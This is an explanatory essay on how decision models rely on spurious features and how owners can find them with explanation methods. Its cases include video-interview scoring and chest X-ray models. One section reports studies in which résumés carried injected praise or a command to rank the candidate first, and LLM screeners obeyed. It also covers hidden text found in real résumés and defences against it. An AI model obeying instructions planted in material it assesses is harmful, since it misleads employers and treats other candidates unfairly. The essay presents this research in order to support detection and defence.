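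Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined to stay independent, and they could not rule out that the company had changed its system after noticing the audit. They report no reply from Crystal and no case of an applicant exploiting either product. They did not test whether the changed scores would have altered a hiring decision.

### A bookshelf in the background

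Retorio, a start-up in Munich, sells software that derives a personality profile from a video interview. Reporters at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, investigated the software in 2021. They could submit videos and read the profiles but could not see the model.

Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes several hundred test clips. In some, an actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits. For others, video producers changed one factor at a time in existing recordings of a varied group of people. The edited recordings give stronger evidence because they keep every word and expression the same, while an actress can't repeat a performance exactly.

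The broadcaster reported that the results sometimes differed considerably. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* gives more detail, though no scores. The software rated one man much more conscientious and much less neurotic with a bookshelf or a picture added behind him than in front of a plain background. It rated the actress less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. Darkening a Black woman's video made the software rate her less agreeable and more neurotic. Changes to the sound had little effect, although the company said that the software also analysed voice.

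Retorio replied that interviewers take such factors into account too. That may be true of clothes, but a bookshelf edited into a finished recording can't reveal anything about the speaker. A co-founder later told MIT Technology Review, which published *We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found*, that the software assists people and is "not an automatic filter". One employer who used it similarly described the result as one of many data points. But a person who reads a profile before an interview may still be influenced by it, and can't tell from the profile whether a bookshelf contributed.

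None of these sources reports a candidate who changed the background to get a better score. After the publicity, anyone could have done so with almost no effort and without saying anything false.

MIT Technology Review also tested the effect of changing something that ought to matter. The journalist Hilke Schellmann answered two automated job interviews by reading a German Wikipedia article aloud. Curious Thing gave her 6 out of 9 for English, down from 8.5 when she had spoken English. MyInterview rated her a 73% match for the job, in the top half of the test applicants. A psychologist working with MyInterview explained that the software had inferred her traits from her voice instead of her words. Curious Thing's co-founder called the test "extremely valuable" because nobody had tried the system in German before. A test with one speaker can't show which features mattered, but it shows that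 a high score did not require a sensible answer.

### Sentences that praise the candidate

Newer screeners often ask a language model to compare résumés, and applicants can try to influence it with a sentence of praise. Baxi, Xu and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the older GPT-4o-mini (*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, 2026). Each model ranked ten invented résumés for an IT support job. The researchers could see the whole ranking, which a real applicant couldn't.

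They added one of two sentences to a résumé. The first described the candidate as exceptionally well qualified, without naming any skill or experience. This is a spurious feature, because anyone can add it without becoming better at the job. The second told the model to rank the candidate above all others, whatever the résumé contained.

In the first experiment all ten candidates had five years of experience and one résumé contained the added sentence.

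| Model | Added sentence | Average gain in places | Rounds in which the rank improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | praise | 4.2 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | command | 4.1 | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | praise | 0.6 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | command | 2.4 | 60% |

If each of the ten résumés is given the added text in turn, the average starting rank is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. Adding one sentence of praise produced nearly that gain with DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-4o-mini, praise usually had no effect, but the few résumés that rose must have jumped almost nine places to produce the average gain of 0.6.

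The advantage faded as more candidates used the same sentence, partly because those candidates then compete with each other for the top places. If *k* of ten equal candidates add the sentence and the model ranks them all above the rest, their average rank improves from 5.5 to (*k* + 1)/2, a gain of (10 − *k*)/2 places. One candidate gains 4.5 places, five gain 2.5 each on average, and ten gain nothing. The measured advantage fell faster than this. When about eight of the ten résumés contained the sentence, DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate was close to zero, though the formula would still allow an average gain of one place. Baxi and colleagues suggest that the sentence stops distinguishing candidates once most of them have it.

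Widespread use still harms candidates who leave the sentence out. In the arithmetic example, they lose *k*/2 places on average, so if eight of the ten candidates use it, the other two fall an average of four places each. The researchers did not measure this loss, but a candidate can only rise in a ranking if another falls.

Real differences between candidates gave some protection. In another experiment, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had only five years. If the model normally ranks the experienced group first, the other five start at an average rank of 8, so one of them can gain at most two places on average without overtaking anyone more experienced. With DeepSeek-V3.2, praise raised a less experienced candidate by 3.0 places on average, and the command raised one by 6.5, almost to the top. With GPT-4o-mini, praise gave no advantage, but the command raised a less experienced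 candidate by 2.6 places. Baxi and colleagues describe such overtaking as occasional, which understates the effect of the command on DeepSeek-V3.2.

The researchers used one job, short lists and invented résumés in these experiments, and did not test a screener that an employer uses. No vendor was involved, so there was no reply to report. The size of the effect may differ in the stronger models that have since appeared.

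### Hidden text in real résumés

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a company that sells recruiting software, for text that a computer can extract but a person can't see. Some applicants had hidden text by matching its colour to the page, for example, or by making it extremely small. Applicants usually can't see the screener's output, so most who hid text were probably guessing at what would help.

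The researchers flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Over 90% of these contained hidden lists of skills, work experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, rather than instructions. Applying the reported shares to the two collections of résumés gives roughly 140 with instructions, or about 7 in every 10,000. Other authors have mistakenly cited the 1% figure as the share with hidden instructions.

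The 1% figure is approximate. In a manual check of part of the data, about 86% of the flagged résumés contained an attempt at manipulation. If that rate holds for the full count, about 1,750 résumés contained one. The researchers still call their figure a lower bound, because their software may have missed some cases. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that neither of two detectors had flagged, but a sample of 100 can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 3%. The true share could therefore be somewhat below 1% or well above it.

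Applicants hid keywords before language models were used for screening, presumably to influence keyword searches. In the collection that goes back to 2019, the flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about attacks on language models caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they tested neither explanation. HireEZ has since built both of their detectors into its products.

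Unlike the month-end date or the bookshelf, hidden instructions don't depend on past cases, so better training data on hiring wouldn't remove the problem. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) traces it to simple screeners that join the employer's instructions and the applicant's résumé into one text, which puts the résumé in the part of the input meant for instructions.

The remedy also differs. An owner can mark the résumé as material to assess and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. In Barach's tests this stopped every attack, while filters alone let 16.7% succeed. But the result was almost inevitable because the tests used a simple program written to ignore commands in the marked area. A real language model may still follow some of them. Even a model that ignored every command could be swayed by a sentence of praise, which it would read as part of the résumé, as the employer intended.

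If an applicant lacks a skill listed in hidden text, the listing is a false statement, like a false income on the lender's form, and the employer needs to verify the skill. If the applicant has the skill, hiding a second mention of it may exploit a screener that counts keywords. In both cases, the employer can compare the text that the software extracts with what a person sees on the page.

### Demonstrations and actual attacks

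The tests differ in how close they came to a real decision, and most of them provide no evidence about adversaries.

| Case | What researchers or reporters saw change | Use by real adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance | The model's verdict on malicious files | None reported |
| Proofpoint | An intermediate spam score | None reported |
| Humantic AI and Crystal | Personality scores | None reported |
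| Retorio | Personality scores | None reported |
| Language models ranking résumés | Rank among ten invented candidates | Not studied |
| Real résumés at hireEZ | Effect not measured | About 2,000 résumés flagged |

Only the hireEZ study observed people outside research trying to manipulate a system, and it had no data on who got an interview. Baxi and colleagues measured an effect but used invented applicants. Together, the studies do not show that 1% of applicants gain four places, because most of the real applicants who tried to manipulate the system hid keywords, which the experiments did not test.

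The lack of reported attacks on the other products is weak evidence that nobody attacked them. Someone who gets malware past an antivirus product has good reason to keep quiet about it. The hireEZ study could count attempts only because hidden text leaves a trace in the file. A bookshelf, a file format or a visible sentence of praise looks the same whether or not the applicant chose it to influence the software.

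## Why owners and affected people do not notice

An applicant's choice of date or background leaves no trace in the file, so the owner has to examine the model itself to find the weakness. Owners usually test the model on held-out data, but models that rely on spurious features tend to pass this test.

### What a held-out test measures

Suppose the lender picks 10,000 past loans at random and keeps them out of the training file. About 400 of them (4%) have month-end dates, and these come from the same vetted staff as the month-end forms in the training file. For about 205 of the 400 (51%), the date turns a refusal into an approval. If the model's probabilities are right for past cases, about 147 of these 205 borrowers repaid.

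A model with the same weights but no date would have predicted default for all 205 and been right about 58 of them. Relying on the date adds 89 correct predictions and raises accuracy on the 10,000 loans from 75.3% to 76.2%. A developer who chose between the two models by their accuracy on this test would pick the flawed one.

Splitting the results by date wouldn't expose the problem, because the model is right about 76% of the time on both month-end forms and other forms. Only month-end forms from people nobody had vetted could expose it, and the lender's file contains none.

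Normally, 4% of forms have a month-end date, and such a date changes the decision for 51% of applicants, so the date decides about 2% of cases. If every applicant chose a month-end date, it would decide 51% of cases, and the lender would approve 76% of applicants, compared with 24% on ordinary dates. The extra borrowers would have an average repayment chance of 28%, but the model would predict 72%. For people without vetting, the model's accuracy would fall from 76% to 54%.

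The change would probably be gradual. If the lender handles 30,000 applications a year and the broker's 300 clients all wait for the end of the month, the lender approves about 150 more loans. Its approval rate rises by half a percentage point, which staff could easily attribute to the economy. Over 100 of those extra loans will default, but perhaps not for a year or more.

Geirhos and colleagues compare the problem to an experiment in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats seemed to be using slight differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. More trials in the same maze would only have reinforced the mistake, but the apparent colour vision disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

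Data from a source not used in training provides a harder test. Fomin (2026) found in *When Benchmarks Lie* that a detector of malicious prompts had a 99.7% chance of ranking a malicious prompt above a harmless one on held-out prompts from its training sources, but only a 91.2% chance on prompts from sources left out of training.

Average accuracy can still hide a failure, even on new data. Waterbirds is a standard set of bird pictures in which water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that ordinary training reached only 57.3% on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. Such models can have high accuracy overall because the unusual combinations are rare.

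Models that do better on familiar data usually also do better on unfamiliar data, and researchers have often taken this as a sign that spurious features rarely matter in practice. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports large groups of new cases where the models that did better on familiar data did worse. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another, although their average performance there was high. The researchers trained thousands of models and deliberately searched for such groups, so the figures don't measure how much an average usually hides.

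### Three causes of opacity

An owner could also look for the flaw by working out which features produced the decisions, but opacity makes this difficult. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises as deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical skill, and the mismatch between very large-scale mathematics and human reasoning. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so the same model can be clear to its developer and opaque to an applicant.

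Secrecy mainly keeps affected people from seeing how a system decides. A lender knows its own formula but may hide it from applicants, either to prevent gaming or simply because it doesn't want to explain itself. Müller calls this "shallow opacity", because the institution could find out the reasons if it wanted to. But if an owner buys its system from a vendor that treats the model as a trade secret, it may know as little as the people affected. An employer, for example, may see only scores.

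Lack of technical knowledge also affects applicants most. Few applicants could work out what a weight of 2.0 on the log-odds means, even if the lender printed the formula on the application form. The managers who approve the model may not understand it either, but they can hire someone who does. Even an expert may not have enough time to review the model. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version.

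The model's size keeps both owners and affected people, even experts, from noticing that the date matters. In a network with millions of weights, no single number shows how much it matters. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes this kind of opacity as a "cognitive mismatch", in which people can't put the model's reasoning into terms they understand. Owners have some control over this opacity because they choose the type of model. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that an understandable model often performs nearly as well as an opaque one.

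None of these causes explains why the invented lender missed its own flaw. Its developers have the formula, understand it and can easily read all four terms. They would see the weight of 2.0 on the date, but the formula would not show them why month-end borrowers had repaid more often. To find the flaw, somebody would have to ask why a date should matter at all, and people seldom ask that about a model that has just passed its test.

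### One input against all of them

An outsider needs only one change that works, and for Cylance's antivirus, text from a single video game was enough. An owner who wants to be sure the system is safe has to rule out every such change, and the number of possible changes grows quickly. On a form with 20 fields and five alternative values for each, there are 142,500 ways to change just three fields.

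Even a very good review can miss a weakness. Suppose a system has 20 weaknesses and the owner has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. There are also many outsiders. If each of 1,000 applicants has a 0.5% chance of finding a weakness by accident, the chance that at least one of them does is over 99%, and that person can tell the others.

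The owner, however, can see the scores, test without limit and remove a field from the model so that no change to that field affects the score. The lender's model has only three features to check, but the owner's task is much harder when a model takes in free text, images or whole files, because nobody can list all the possible changes.

An affected person usually sees only one decision. If the lender refuses an applicant on an ordinary date, the applicant has no reason to suspect that the date mattered, and the refusal is reasonable if they would probably default. Someone approved because of a month-end date has no reason to complain, at least until they can't afford the repayments.

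Applicants who compared their results with a few others wouldn't learn much. Among ten randomly chosen applicants, there is a 66% chance that none has a month-end date. Finding one who does and was approved would prove little, because the lender also approves some applicants with other dates.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that the results of decision systems are spread over many people, and that often only the organisation that makes the decisions can evaluate them. Even that organisation may not know how good its system is. They compare such systems to what economists call *credence goods*, which buyers can't value accurately even after using them.

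### Four million job applications

Pymetrics sold employers models that judged job applicants by how they played online games. For each role, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, using records from December 2018 to December 2022. The study examined disparities between racial groups, not deliberate exploitation, and it didn't identify the features behind the disparities or establish that any of those features was spurious.

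Under US guidelines, a group's selection rate can prompt an investigation if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which is above the 0.80 threshold. Pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in its published analysis.

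The results looked different for individual positions. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) failed the test, even after a correction for the number of positions tested. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and those positions received about 15% of applications from this group. Bommasani and colleagues expect the true numbers to be higher, because most applicants had not stated their race.

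Bana explained in an interview, Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, how an average can hide such gaps. A model might favour one group for warehouse jobs and another for finance jobs. Here is an invented case in which each group sends 1,000 applications to each type of job:

| Job | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70% | 50% | 0.71 |
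| Finance | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Both together | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |

Bana said the data roughly followed this pattern. But only 0.5% of positions failed the test for White applicants, so opposite gaps are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The average could also hide a large gap that affects only some applications. If the ratio were 0.70 for a quarter of Black applicants' applications and 0.97 for the rest, the average would be about 0.90. Similarly, the lender's overall figures hide the 2% of cases that the date decides.

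Few people could have seen the pattern. Applicants sent an average of 1.24 applications to positions that used pymetrics, and most sent only one. Employers could have checked their own positions, but Bana said that buyers tend to take a vendor's audit at face value and that firms often seem not to know how their filters affect the applicant pool. An employer that interviews only the people the model recommends also never learns how the others would have performed. Pymetrics had the data from every employer. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that its current owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

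A shared vendor also links hiring decisions that look separate to the applicant. Different companies shared 42 of the models, and an applicant got the same score at every company that used the same model. Pymetrics also reused each person's game results for 330 days, so applying again within that time usually involved no new assessment. If a shared model relied on a spurious feature, the mistake would affect applicants at every employer using that model, and an outsider who discovered the feature at one company could exploit it at the others.

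Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each rejection were independent and had the overall average probability of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. Some of these repeated rejections may be justified, because good models would all reject an applicant unsuited to the work. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability.

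They compared the results with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants that every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is weaker evidence that shared vendors cause repeated rejections than it seems, because the experimenters designed the applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, which gives even independent employers a reason to reject the same people.

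Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. Someone who had applied once or twice and been rejected could not have known that.

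## Using explanations to find what the model relies on

Owners can ask for an explanation of any decision their system makes, or of all of them. Because an explanation shows which features the model used, it can expose reliance on a spurious feature even if the model passes a held-out test. How well this works depends on the question the owners ask and the cases they pick.

### What an explanation has to answer

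A group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists set out what people usually want from an explanation. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, argue that it should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the result. To do so, it has to answer at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
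- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

Suppose two people apply to the invented lender, both with average income and debt of 0.3. The lender refuses the one with an ordinary date and approves the one with a month-end date. If the owner asks for the main factor in the refusal, the answer is debt. If the owner asks what would have changed the decision, a month-end date is one answer, but so are less debt and more income. Only comparing the two applicants singles out the date, because nothing else differs between them.

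Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that people normally demand an explanation when they already suspect a mistake, as when a surgeon refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon. The lender has no such warning because its decisions look reasonable and nobody complains, so it has to examine decisions that seem fine, including approvals.

### Reading the whole model

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that a simple model is its own best explanation, because it represents itself perfectly and people can understand it. The lender's four-term equation is such a model.

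A reviewer can go through the terms one at a time and write down why changing each feature would change the chance of repayment. The reviewer can explain income and debt in a sentence but will find no reason for the date, which exposes the problem without running the model.

The method stops working when the list of terms gets long. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can follow a prediction that depends on hundreds or thousands of features, even if every weight is visible. They add that a formula with five to ten features is unsuitable for classifying text. Images are harder still, because the weight of a single pixel means nothing to a reader.

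### Shapley values

When a model is too complex to read, its owner can compute an attribution for each decision. One common method uses *Shapley values* from game theory, which divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff.

The calculation starts from the model's average output over all applicants. It then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how much the average output changes at each step. Because the change can depend on the order, the calculation covers every possible order and averages the results. As a formula, the share of feature *i* is

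φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*. v(S) is the average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the file. The factorial fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

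When features work together, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are revealed. Suppose a different model adds 2.0 to the score only if a form has a month-end date and arrived online, and we compare such a form with a paper form that has another date. Revealing the date first changes nothing, and then revealing that the form arrived online adds 2.0. In the opposite order, the date adds the 2.0. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets 1.0, although an applicant who already applies online would gain 2.0 by switching to a month-end date.

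Lundberg and Lee call their version SHAP. They proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive type that meet three conditions: the shares add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. An exact calculation requires the average output for every set of features. There are 8 sets for the lender's three features but over a million for 20, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample.

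For a model that adds up weighted features, there is a shortcut. If the features are independent, the contribution of each one is

weight × (value − mean)

The lender's average score is −0.92 in log-odds, because 4% of forms have a month-end date and −1.0 + 2.0 × 0.04 = −0.92. The two applicants break down like this:

| | Ordinary date | Month-end date |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −0.92 | −0.92 |
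| Income (average) | 0 | 0 |
| Debt (0.3) | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Date | −0.08 | +1.92 |
| Total | −1.36 | +0.64 |

The date gets +1.92 instead of its full weight of 2.0 because the form is compared with the average form, not with an ordinary one. On the refused form, the date looks negligible. An owner who explained only refusals on ordinary dates could read thousands of these attributions and never see the date lower the score by more than 0.08.

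### Why an average ranks the date last

Owners often summarise many attributions by averaging their absolute values for each feature. The date's attribution has a size of 0.08 on 96% of forms and 1.92 on the other 4%, so its average is 0.15. The averages for income and debt are 0.64 and 0.96. The date, which outsiders can exploit, therefore ranks last, and a reviewer with little time might not get that far.

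The average contribution fairly describes what moved past decisions, since the date rarely did. But an outsider cares how far a feature could move the next decision. On month-end forms, the date contributes 1.92, which is more than income contributes on 98% of all forms and more than debt contributes on 89%.

Ranking features by their largest possible effect moves the date up the list, but only if the ranking is limited to changes an applicant could make. The second column of numbers below is for a change from two standard deviations below average to two above, or from an ordinary date to a month-end one. The last column uses the costs from the lender's threat model and assumes nobody spends more than the $2,000 an approval is worth.

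| Feature | Average size of contribution | Effect over the usual range | Largest effect for $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.96 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Income | 0.64 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| Date | 0.15 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The date still comes last when features are ranked by their effect over their usual range, because large differences in debt and income matter more. It comes first, by a factor of five, when the ranking limits how much an applicant can spend on changing a feature. Waiting until the end of the month costs $20 and would turn 68% of refusals on ordinary dates into approvals, compared with about 13% for paying off $2,000 of debt. An owner that can't estimate these costs can still identify the features that applicants can change for almost nothing and rank those by their effect.

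### Local surrogates

Ribeiro and colleagues developed LIME, which explains a model's decisions without looking inside it. LIME fits a small surrogate that only has to match the model on cases similar to the one it explains, whereas a surrogate model normally copies a system's behaviour on all inputs.

For a text, the software makes thousands of variants by deleting words at random. For an image, it greys out patches. It runs the model on each variant and gives more weight to variants that are closer to the original. Then it fits a simple formula *g* that predicts the model's output *f* from which parts are present, by minimising

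Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where z is a variant, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is its weight, D is its distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues simply set a maximum number of words or patches, such as ten. In 2016, explaining one decision of a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one by an image network took about ten minutes.

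For the approved loan application, the parts might be "debt above average" and "month-end date". The predicted chance of repayment is 65% with both, 73% without the debt, 20% without the month-end date and 27% without either. A formula fitted to these four results assigns about +46 percentage points to the date and about −7 to the debt. The refused application has no month-end date to remove, so its explanation can't include one. Similarly, an explanation of a résumé without the word "baseball" won't show that adding the word would help.

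The choice of cases therefore matters as much as the method. Ribeiro and colleagues also wrote a procedure that picks a few explanations that together cover as many important features as possible. Among the lender's forms, it would start with a month-end form, because only the explanations for those forms include the date. Ten forms picked at random would probably include none from month-end.

To check whether LIME finds the features a model uses, the researchers trained models that used at most ten words to classify any product review. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. Lundberg and Lee later showed that the same kind of fit produces Shapley values when the variants are given a different set of weights.

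### The husky and the wolf

In the best-known test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the model's predictions. Eight were right, but the model misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations showing which patches of each picture had influenced the model.

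| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The result supports the use of explanations, but the test was easy because the model had a single, glaring flaw and its two mistakes were already clues to it. No comparison group took a second look at the pictures without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time to think.

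In a second example from the same paper, the flaw was accidental. A model that sorted online discussion posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it used words such as "Posting", which comes from message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the model was right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

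The researchers then removed many of the suspicious words and trained a second model. It scored lower than the first on held-out posts, at 89%, but higher on the web pages, at 69%. People recruited online, who had no expertise in machine learning, compared explanations from the two models, and most judged that the second would work better in the real world.

### Counterfactual explanations

To find counterfactual explanations, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for the altered case x′ that is as close as possible to the real case x but gets the desired output y′. They minimise

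λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

The first part is small when the model's output is near the target, and the second part is small when the altered case is near the original. The search repeats with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to the target. Software can run the search from several random starting points to find different altered cases.

The answer depends on the distance *d*. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features after dividing each by its *median absolute deviation*, which is the median distance of past cases from the median case. This makes a change count for less if the feature varies a lot, and it favours answers that change only a few features.

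This distance would never propose the month-end date. At least half of all forms have an ordinary date, so the median is 0 and the median distance from it is also 0. The formula would divide by zero, and software that treats the result as infinite rules the date out. For the refused applicant, the three ways to get approved compare as follows:

| Change | Plain distance | Divided by median absolute deviation | Cost to applicant |
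|---|---|---|---|
| Debt lower by 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.68 | $6,800 |
| Income higher by 1.7 | 1.70 | 2.52 | $17,000 |
| Month-end date | 1.00 | division by zero | $20 |

With the suggested distance, the explanation points to the applicant's debt, which is useful advice for someone who wants to repay a loan. If the distance instead measures how hard each change is for the applicant, the explanation points to the date. An owner looking for weaknesses should use the second version, because an outsider would make the same calculation. Wachter and colleagues say that their distance is only a starting point to refine for each task, and that the search is essentially the one other researchers use to fool image classifiers.

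Their example shows how a counterfactual can expose a feature the model relies on. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, using data known to produce models biased against Black students. Then they asked what changes would give each of five students an average predicted score. All five needed a different exam score, but the two Black students also needed to be White.

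With a suitable distance, a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the prediction for that student depended on race. The counterfactuals for the White students didn't change race, even though they came from the same network, so a feature can affect a model's predictions without appearing in every counterfactual. An owner who gets a hundred counterfactuals that don't change the date therefore can't conclude that the date has no effect.

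### Clustering explanations to find rare strategies

A model can use one set of features for most cases and another for a few. Someone reading explanations one by one may miss this, because there are too many to read and the unusual ones are rare. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) first used software to sort the explanations into groups.

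Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching people's reactions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), researchers now use "Clever Hans" for any model that relies on shortcuts in its training data instead of relevant features.

For each picture, Lapuschkin and colleagues computed a *heatmap*, an attribution that gives every pixel a number. Their method, *layer-wise relevance propagation*, starts with the model's output and works backwards. At each layer it divides the score of a unit among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

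Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the score of unit *j* in the later layer, and zᵢⱼ is unit *i*'s contribution to unit *j*. When the calculation reaches the pixels, their scores add up to the original output.

The next steps shrink all heatmaps to the same small size and group similar ones using spectral clustering. The clustering also produces a series of numbers, and a large jump between consecutive numbers indicates that the groups are well separated. A person then looks at a few heatmaps from each group.

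The researchers applied this to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs that many laboratories used to compare models. They found four strategies for recognising horses:

- a horse with its rider
- wooden hurdles and other signs of a riding competition
- a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from, in upright pictures
- the same tag in wide pictures

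About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag in a lower corner. The classifier stopped labelling a horse picture as a horse when the researchers cut out the tag, and it labelled a picture of a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag in.

The classifier's test scores had not revealed that it relied on the tag. Its average precision on horses was 80.45%, close to the 81.60% of a neural network that ignored the tag. A score of 100% would mean ranking every picture with a horse above every picture without one. The tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade in one of the field's standard datasets.

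The neural network also had a flaw. It only accepted square pictures, so the developers padded the others by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network learned to recognise aeroplanes by them. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand, and noticed it only after software grouped the heatmaps. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

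In the lender's case, a chart of each feature's contributions would be enough. The contributions of income and debt form smooth bell curves, while the date's form two spikes, with 96% of forms at −0.08 and 4% at +1.92. A small, separate group like this is worth checking even if it has little effect on the average. Clustering the forms by all three contributions at once might work less well, because debt varies so much that the software could split the forms by debt first.

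### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the owner can see and on the type of input.

| Method | When to choose it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole model | There are few features and each has a plain meaning | The formula |
| Shapley values | The input is a form with many fields, and the owner wants shares that add up to the score | Scores, past cases and many runs of the model |
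| LIME | The input is text or an image, or the system comes from a vendor that hides the model | Scores and thousands of runs per case |
| Counterfactual explanations | The owner wants to know what could reverse a decision | Many runs and a realistic estimate of what changes cost |
| Clustering explanations | There are thousands of cases, and the model may treat a few of them differently | An attribution for every case and a person to inspect the groups |

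An owner whose model is simple enough to read should start by reading it, because every other method gives only a partial view. For a complex model, counterfactuals that account for how hard each change would be for the applicant are closest to what an outsider would look for, and attributions on approved cases can suggest which features to include in the search. All these methods can miss a feature or point to the wrong one, so the owner still needs to check any suspected feature with a paired test.

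### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

The tests with wolves and horses used research models that weren't used for important decisions. In 2020, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) rebuilt such models to find out what they relied on.

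Most earlier groups had taken their positive and negative scans from different places. DeGrave and colleagues did the same for their first dataset, which combined 112,120 negative scans from one US hospital with 408 positive scans that other researchers had collected from scientific articles and websites. A system could then use any difference between the two sources as a sign of the disease. Janizek told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that a system can then "recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology". The second dataset seemed safer because all its scans came from one region of Spain.

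Models trained on the first dataset did well on held-out scans from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on the second. Models trained on the Spanish scans also did much worse on the other dataset. Simpler models did no better.

The drop showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also often highlighted arrows, the edges of the picture, the position of the shoulders and the letters that staff place on a scan to mark left and right. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

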